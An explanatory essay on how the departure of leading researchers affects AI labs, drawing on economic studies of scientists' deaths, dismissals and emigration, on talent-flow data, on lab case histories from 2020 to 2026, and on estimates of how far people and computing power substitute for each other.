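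Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 per cent less than the comparison group. Their citation-weighted patents were down 15 per cent, mostly in patents they would have shared with the dead inventor.

Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had worked for the same employer as an inventor who died but had never shared a patent with them. From this comparison, they concluded that disruption at the company did not explain the co-inventors' losses. The losses were largest in close teams, which suggested that people become more productive together as they gain shared experience. Most of the inventors who died were not stars, so even an ordinary engineer may be hard for close partners to replace, including when the company can easily fill the post.

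If that is also true of AI research, a lab gains more by hiring an established team than by hiring the same people one at a time. The group that left OpenAI for Anthropic kept the working relationships with each other that had helped produce GPT-3, while the collaborators who stayed at OpenAI lost theirs with the people who left.

### What the field gains

The death of a leading scientist can harm his collaborators but benefit his field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after long illnesses. They used software that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been working, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

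After a star died, his collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields. Scientists who had never worked with him published 8.6 per cent more. Because collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, the increase outweighed the fall. The table shows what these estimates imply for a subfield with 100 papers, excluding the star's own.

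| Authors | Papers without the death | Papers after the death |
|---|---|---|
| The star's collaborators | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Everyone else | 89.0 | 96.7 |
| Total | 100.0 | 105.4 |

Azoulay and colleagues directly estimated the change in the total at about 5.2 per cent, close to the figure in the table, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. They were more certain that different people were writing the papers. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and those papers were unusually good, judging by citations. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent, but no more in the least cited quarter.

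The newcomers had apparently stayed away because they did not want to compete with a famous scientist. They entered mainly where the star had been especially eminent. Few of the stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel and another three had edited journals. The stars' collaborators may have had more power to keep newcomers out. Among the subfields of the most cited stars, papers by outsiders rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more of them did.

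These results are consistent with the losses in *Superstar Extinction* because the two studies counted different people's work. *Superstar Extinction* followed the star's co-authors wherever they published, while the later study followed everyone who published on the star's topics. A team can therefore lose a great deal when its leader goes, even though the field loses little. Collaborators' output also fell much further within the subfield than it had overall in *Superstar Extinction*, which suggests that some of them moved to other topics.

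A gain to the star's subfield is not necessarily a gain to science, though. The newcomers came from other subfields, which may have lost what this one gained, as in a vacancy chain.

### Colleagues and departments in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove "non-Aryans" and political opponents from public employment, including university posts. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of the economist Fabian Waldinger's research, reports that 13 to 18 per cent of university researchers were dismissed in 1933 and 1934. Those dismissed included several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half their researchers, while others at the same university lost none.

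In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists who stayed in departments that lost many colleagues with scientists in departments that lost few or none. He found no evidence that losing local colleagues changed a scientist's output, even when those colleagues were among the best in their fields.

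Working in the same building is different from working together, which may explain why that result seems to conflict with the American studies. An early draft of Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* reported that the quality of a professor's co-authors strongly affected his output, while the quality of his department did not. The quality of the local professors did matter a great deal for doctoral students, presumably because they had no network outside the university yet.

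The departments themselves suffered lasting harm. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely output varies, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

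Waldinger's two findings are compatible. The scientists who remained were as productive as before, but the department lost the work of those who left and struggled to replace them. Losing a star did much more damage than losing an ordinary scientist because stars attract other successful scientists. A study of individual colleagues would miss this effect because the scientists a star would have attracted never joined the department.

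The departure of AI professors for companies may also affect students more than colleagues. Gofman and Jin counted professors' departures from North American universities and found that students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, taught at leading universities or worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students learned less about AI.

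This is weaker causal evidence than the studies of deaths and dismissals, because the professors chose to leave. Start-ups are also a poor measure of frontier research. A talented student who did not found a company may have joined Google or OpenAI instead, and the frontier may have gained. But if the professors' departures left students knowing less about AI, hiring a professor also harms people who would have become researchers years later.

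### When Soviet mathematicians emigrated

About 10 per cent of Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, many of them to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet specialities with those whose research did not, before and after the influx.

The Americans in the overlapping areas became less productive and wrote fewer of the most important papers. They also became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics grew much as a result. The field had limited room, so some of the newcomers displaced Americans already there. A new lab adds jobs to a field rather than job seekers, so its recruits are less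 likely to displace anyone.

Borjas and Doran later studied the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union, separating three kinds of loss that other studies tend to combine. Mathematicians whose peers emigrated might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the economists used peers' surnames to predict who would lose them. Anti-Semitism had made Jewish mathematicians more likely to leave, and having peers with Jewish surnames was unlikely by itself to change a mathematician's output suddenly around 1992.

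| Who emigrated | Effect on the papers of a mathematician who stayed |
|---|---|
| Colleagues at the same institution | Little or none |
| An additional 10 per cent of the people working on the same topics | About 7 per cent more a year |
| 10 per cent of collaborators, for those with very good co-authors | About 8 per cent fewer a year |

These three results match the pattern in the other studies. Losing nearby colleagues did not hurt German professors, but losing co-authors did hurt American biologists. The gain to people working on the same topics resembles the growth in papers by outsiders after a star's death. Borjas and Doran attribute the gain to competition, because a rival who leaves frees resources for others.

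### How far do the results apply to AI labs?

A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI keeps doing research, so the studies of deaths probably exaggerate the loss to the field. They may be a better guide to the loss at Google. The exiled Germans and the Soviet emigrants are closer comparisons, since many of them also kept working elsewhere. But most of the German exiles left the country, and their joint work with the people who stayed nearly ended. A researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI may still live in the same city as her former colleagues and meet them at conferences.

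After a leading scientist moves to another lab, how much her old team can still learn from her depends on what the new lab lets her share. When OpenAI published most of its research, people at Google could read and use it. As labs became more secretive, the old team lost more when a researcher left, even if she kept advancing the frontier without publishing much.

Her influence on other people moves with her too. If ten close collaborators at the old lab each become 8 per cent less productive after she leaves, that lab loses the equivalent of 0.8 of a researcher in addition to her own work. If she eventually makes ten people at the new lab more productive by the same amount, the field loses nothing. But Jaravel and colleagues' results suggest that she and her new colleagues may need years to work together as well as the old team did. The loss at the old lab may also build up slowly, so the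 field's net loss in the meantime is probably smaller than either lab's own figures would imply.

AI companies can replace people more easily than German universities could in the 1930s. They can raise their offers until somebody accepts, and hire from abroad or from other companies. This limits the old lab's loss, but the replacement may come from a university, which then loses a researcher and a teacher. Money is less useful for replacing a leader whose presence attracted other good researchers. If Waldinger's finding about stars holds at an AI lab, Ilya Sutskever's departure would have led some researchers to later decide against joining Google.

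Computing power makes a larger difference. A biologist's death may end his grants and close his laboratory, but a researcher who leaves Google does not take its chips with her. A standard economic formula shows why this matters:

> **Output** = people^*a* × computing power^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when output depends more on people. In Waldinger's German departments, losing a tenth of the people did four times as much short-run damage as losing a tenth of the buildings and equipment, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.8. At that value, a lab that loses a tenth of its researchers and keeps all its computing power produces about 8 per cent less. The loss is 5 per cent if *a* is 0.5 and 2 per cent if *a* is 0.2.

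Nobody has measured *a* for frontier AI, and it has probably changed. In 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI was short of people with ideas to try, which suggests *a* was high, but he was also asking for more chips. The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, so it is a poor guide to the effect of losing the one person who knows how to keep a huge training run from failing.

A departure may also free computing power for the remaining staff, who could then benefit as the Soviet mathematicians did when their rivals emigrated. If a lab's leading scientist has been using a third of its chips for his own project, his resignation makes them available for other people's ideas, some of which may be better. In biology, outsiders could enter a star scientist's subfield after his death with their own grants and laboratories. But an outsider needs far more money to train a frontier model, so the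 new ideas would probably have to come from people already at a large lab.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang thought collaboration might work differently in fields where progress depends more on equipment. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warned against applying their results to "big science", such as particle physics, where a few very large teams do most of the work. In 2012, frontier AI was closer to biology, but by the 2020s it looked much more like particle physics, except that the teams belonged to competing companies.

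The effects of a departure are also hard to measure because they may take years to appear. Biologists' output took three or four years to show a clear fall, and Jaravel and colleagues followed inventors for eight. OpenAI went from its first staff to GPT-3 in less than five years. A lab that releases a strong model six months after its chief scientist resigns may be finishing work he began. By the time any loss would be visible, the lab may have hired hundreds of people and bought many times as many chips, which could easily hide the loss.

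## Did AI labs slow down when leading researchers left?

The large AI labs lost many of their best-known people between 2020 and 2026, yet most of them kept releasing stronger models. The labs were growing fast, so this is only weak evidence that the people who left were easy to replace.

### How many researchers moved

Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki left out managers and executives. Its figures may therefore miss some of the most prominent departures, such as that of Noam Shazeer, who was a vice-president at Google.

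Zeki found that Google DeepMind gained about 12 of these people for every one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for every one it lost in the third quarter of 2026. About 60 per cent of those who left in the year before the analysis went to three rival labs, with 25 per cent joining Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI. Some of the others founded start-ups that also do frontier research.

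The ratio also falls when a lab hires more slowly, so the drop from 12 to two does not mean that six times as many people were leaving. Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, so the figure of 12 is too high if Zeki counted Brain's staff as new arrivals.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention instead. It looked at people a company had hired at least two years earlier and calculated how many had stayed for at least two years.

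| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22, in 2025 | 152% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 2, in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7, in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3, in 2025 | Not reported |

DeepMind kept nearly as many of its recruits as Anthropic did, but had far fewer arrivals per departure. OpenAI lost recruits faster than DeepMind and still had almost six arrivals for each departure. The ratio of arrivals to departures therefore depends mostly on how fast a company is growing. But SignalFire's data end in 2024, and DeepMind may have become worse at keeping people since then.

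SignalFire relied on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) notes that two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 had not changed their public profiles. SignalFire also had to count Meta as a whole, because its AI labs have no separate LinkedIn page, so Meta's 64 per cent retention rate includes people who sell advertising. *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (Semafor, 2025) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have such short histories that their retention is hard to judge.

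Zeki also compared the specialities of the people who joined and left DeepMind. Experts on language models and on systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners, which Nolan describes as a net loss. But if DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, about 31 of these experts joined for every 19 who left. DeepMind probably had more of them at the end of the year than at the start, though the newcomers may have been less experienced.

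A move between labs can also take a researcher away from the frontier for a while. DeepMind has reportedly made some staff wait six to 12 months before joining a rival, paying their normal salaries while they do no work, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). In the net-effect formula, each of these moves starts with a loss of half to one researcher-year.

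### OpenAI after Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, left at the end of 2020, as did several of their colleagues. Over the next 18 months OpenAI introduced the text-to-image model DALL·E, the code-writing model Codex, and DALL·E 2, a much better version of the first. The first DALL·E appeared within weeks of the departures, so OpenAI must have done most of that work beforehand. Codex was a version of GPT-3 with further training on code, so it also depended on what the people who left had built.

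OpenAI's main series of language models did slow down. GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 took nearly three more years. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, 20 months after the founders left, then spent months testing and improving it. Losing GPT-3's leaders may have caused some of the delay, but so may building a much larger computer.

No rival overtook OpenAI in the meantime, at least with the public. Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but was slow to turn it into a product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic did not release a model to the public until 2023.

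OpenAI's computing budget grew rapidly over the same period. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that Microsoft at first gave OpenAI discounted computing but could not afford to continue as the bill rose. In a 2022 email about the partnership, he complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion the next year, according to *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster*.

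OpenAI also had able people ready to take over. Jakub Pachocki, who led GPT-4's pretraining, had been there since at least January 2017, so OpenAI filled the most important gap from inside. But this took Pachocki away from other work he could have done. If Amodei had stayed too, OpenAI might have produced GPT-4 sooner, or something else as well.

### OpenAI and Meta after Meta's 2025 hiring

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

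Sam Altman conceded that Meta had hired a "few great people" from OpenAI but said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. He had an incentive to say so, but OpenAI's releases show no obvious damage. It launched GPT-5 in August 2025, too soon for the departures to have made much difference, and had reached GPT-5.4 by April 2026. OpenAI had also lost Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in 2024, and it released GPT-5 about 15 months after Sutskever left.

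Meta is a better test because its staff changed much more. Reviewers widely dismissed its Llama 4 model as a failure in April 2025. Jackson reported that by that August, only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on the first Llama model still worked there. Of the cases here, Meta looks most like a lab that declined after losing its team. But Llama 4's failure may have caused some of the departures, and many other people at Meta worked on the model.

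The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta reported that it scored 89.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, against 92.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8 for GPT-5.4 and 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark beat all three on a hard set of health questions. Kahn advised some caution, because Meta had used special unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise that model's published scores. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark the company's most credible model yet, but also described early research problems and internal politics.

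An upgrade, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July. In October, 14 months after Meta began rebuilding its AI work, the company's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced larger models with leading results on personal and professional tasks. Meta had gone from an embarrassing failure to the frontier in about a year and a half.

The new recruits were only one of the reasons. Meta had also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, and it trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. It had reorganised its AI staff more than once.

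Meta said it could match its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. Better ideas could explain that improvement, which a bigger training run cannot produce. Some of those ideas may have come from the recruits and others from a year of published research by the whole field. The recruits may also have brought knowledge of how OpenAI and Google trained their models, which would help Meta catch up without advancing the frontier much.

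### Google after the transformer's authors left

All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 transformer paper had left Google by 2023, most of them to start companies. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, and Niki Parmar later joined Anthropic. Noam Shazeer's departure is the best documented. He helped build LaMDA and left in 2021, frustrated that Google was so slow to turn it into a product (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). He and his colleague Daniel de Freitas then founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

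In the next 18 months OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Google took nearly four months to answer with Bard, its own chatbot. Shazeer had left because Google was already slow, so the delay doesn't show that losing him slowed it down. A leaked memo attributed to him had criticised the company as bureaucratic and averse to risk. Google could release Bard so soon after ChatGPT because it still had the necessary staff and technology.

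In August 2024 Google brought Shazeer back in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The price is evidence that Google thought he was very hard to replace, but it also covered a team of his researchers and a licence to Character.AI's technology, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main series of models. Google's results rose and then slipped while he was there. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on GPQA, but by June Google's models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards. By then Google had gone four months without a major new release, while Anthropic had updated Opus twice and introduced its Mythos models. Google's recovery after ChatGPT also came from treating ChatGPT as an emergency, merging its two AI labs and having more computing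 power than almost anyone else.

In June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026), where he is to lead research on how to design models. Google's shares fell more than 5 per cent on the Monday after he and John Jumper announced their departures. The fall shows how much investors feared the loss, but it will not be possible to judge whether Google slowed down in the 18 months after Shazeer's announcement until December 2027.

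If Google falls behind in 2027, it will still be difficult to tell how much of the decline is due to Shazeer's departure. In August 2026 Google also lost Jeff Dean, who had helped start Google Brain, and three other senior researchers, who left to found a company called Discovery Loop. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind on the same afternoon.

Jumper's move to Anthropic is also too recent to judge. He shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed him. AlphaFold is not a general AI system, so if Jumper works on Claude itself rather than using it for biology, Anthropic may have brought him into frontier research even though he came from another leading lab.

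### Thinking Machines

Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, had about 60 people before she announced it in February 2025, including 20 from her former employer, OpenAI. By January 2026, co-founder Andrew Tulloch had gone to Meta, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that at least two more researchers were leaving.

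Until then, Thinking Machines had released some research on training methods and one product, Tinker, which helps developers adapt existing models. Tinker came out in October 2025, before most of these departures, so losing the co-founders cannot explain why the company had not released more by January. The lack of products may instead have encouraged people to leave. The 18 months after the co-founders' departure end in July 2027.

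OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were releasing new models every few months at the time. They could also pay more in cash and buy more chips. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the departures. The researcher also said an unclear product plan had frustrated staff, though the company had recently settled it.

Zoph's career shows that a researcher who moves to another lab does not always stay in research. He was OpenAI's vice-president for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. After working at Thinking Machines, he returned to OpenAI as head of enterprise sales, and he had left again by June 2026. A list of his employers would show his moves between frontier labs but not his change from research to sales.

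### Can a strong team do without people from Western labs?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, is a different test of how hard frontier researchers are to replace. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, reasoned well enough to alarm American investors. If building such a model required experience at OpenAI or Google, DeepSeek should have had many of their former employees.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, searched a database of academic publications for the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers and found career histories for 201 of them. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two more papers and found similar results.

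| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known careers | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any link to an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |

A link to an American institution could be a degree, a visiting post or a job. Of the 49 authors with such a link in 2025, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. The authors had links to 499 institutions in total, only 17 of them private companies. Very few of the authors can have published research while working at a Western AI lab.

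Some of the recorded links may also be mistakes. They include current posts at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company, which suggests that the database sometimes merged the records of two people with the same name. Such errors would exaggerate the ties between DeepSeek's staff and the United States.

The figures are less clear-cut for the core team, the 31 people who worked on every paper. Only ten of them had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a much smaller share than among the other authors. DeepSeek's researchers also weren't beginners. Their median h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written, was 7, compared with 6 for the researchers credited on a report on OpenAI's o1 model.

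DeepSeek is good evidence that a team can reach the frontier without hiring from the Western labs, but weaker evidence that a team could have done so if those labs hadn't existed. DeepSeek's models use the transformer, which Google published, and R1 came four months after OpenAI showed with o1 what a reasoning model could do. DeepSeek also had a great deal of computing power. The widely quoted $6 million cost of its V3 model covered only the last training run, and outside experts put the full cost of computing closer to half a billion dollars.

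### People and computing power

Sutskever has stressed different needs for AI progress at different times. In a February 2016 email to Elon Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that AI was held back by a lack of key ideas and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". Large clusters of chips were well worth having, he wrote, but would "play a less important role". At the trial in May 2026, he compared the effect of more computing on OpenAI's progress to "the difference between an ant and a cat", and said that without funding there would be "no big computer".

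Both statements could have been true when they were made. In 2016 nobody had invented the transformer or measured how much language models improve with size, so additional chips were less useful. Each statement also suited its context. The email was part of a discussion about hiring, while the testimony helped to justify OpenAI's decision to seek profits, a decision that gave Sutskever a very large stake.

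Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far AI labs can substitute computing power for people. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, but the answer also affects how much a lab loses when researchers leave. They estimated staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. The basic equation is:

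> ln(research computing power per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much labs change their mix of computing power and staff when the relative price of the two changes. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a lab uses 2 per cent more computing per employee. People and computing power are substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning a lab can fairly easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, neither can replace the other.

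Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which makes people and computing power strong substitutes. A useful experiment often has to be nearly as large as a leading model, so they then measured computing power by how many experiments of that size a lab could run. They calculated this by dividing the lab's research computing by the computing it used to train its models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 0, the value at which people and computing power can't substitute for each other.

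The estimates disagree because one uses the price of computing, which fell, and the other uses the price of an experiment, which rose. For example, suppose wages double, the price of computing falls by 90%, and a leading model needs 100 times as much computing. Relative to wages, computing becomes 20 times cheaper, but an experiment the size of a leading model becomes five times as expensive. If a lab buys far more computing per employee, it seems by the first measure to be replacing expensive people with cheap computing. By the second, it is paying for experiments despite their rising price, presumably because people cannot do the same job.

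| Data or method | σ using total research computing | σ using large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave similar results, but calculating computing prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which implies that people and computing power are weak complements.

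The second estimate has a more serious weakness. Labs rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used one-third as much as training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a lab could run the same every year. They acknowledge that it could make the result badly wrong. Their staff figures also include people who do no research.

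The estimates have very different implications for a lab that loses people. The next table applies the same type of formula that Whitfill and Wu use, with equal weight on people and computing power, to a hypothetical lab that starts with just enough of each. It assumes the size of the lab's leading models stays the same.

| What happens to the lab | Change in research output if σ is 2.58 | Change if σ is 0 |
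|---|---|---|
| Loses a tenth of its researchers | −5% | −10% |
| Keeps its researchers and doubles its research computing | +47% | 0% |
| Loses a tenth and doubles its research computing | +41% | −10% |

If σ is 2.58, new chips would hide the loss almost completely. Output would rise by 41 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if nobody had left, and outsiders might conclude that the departures had done no harm. OpenAI could have been in this position after 2020. If σ is 0, new chips do not help, and the lab recovers only by hiring. Neither column applies to the loss of a star researcher such as Shazeer.

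Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on how a shortage of computing for experiments might hold back AI research, but leaves that shortage out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that human labour could also be a bottleneck if AI agents can do only some parts of research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the labs' research before 2025, so their estimates may already be out of date.

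If people and computing power cannot replace each other, losing a researcher slows a lab more when it is short of people than when it is short of computing power. According to Sutskever, OpenAI was short of people in 2017, so each researcher it lost would have left chips idle. Kahn and Goldman reported that by January 2026 the established labs were frequently complaining that they were short of computing power. Losing an ordinary researcher may therefore have slowed OpenAI much less in 2026 than in 2017, because colleagues could use that researcher's chips.
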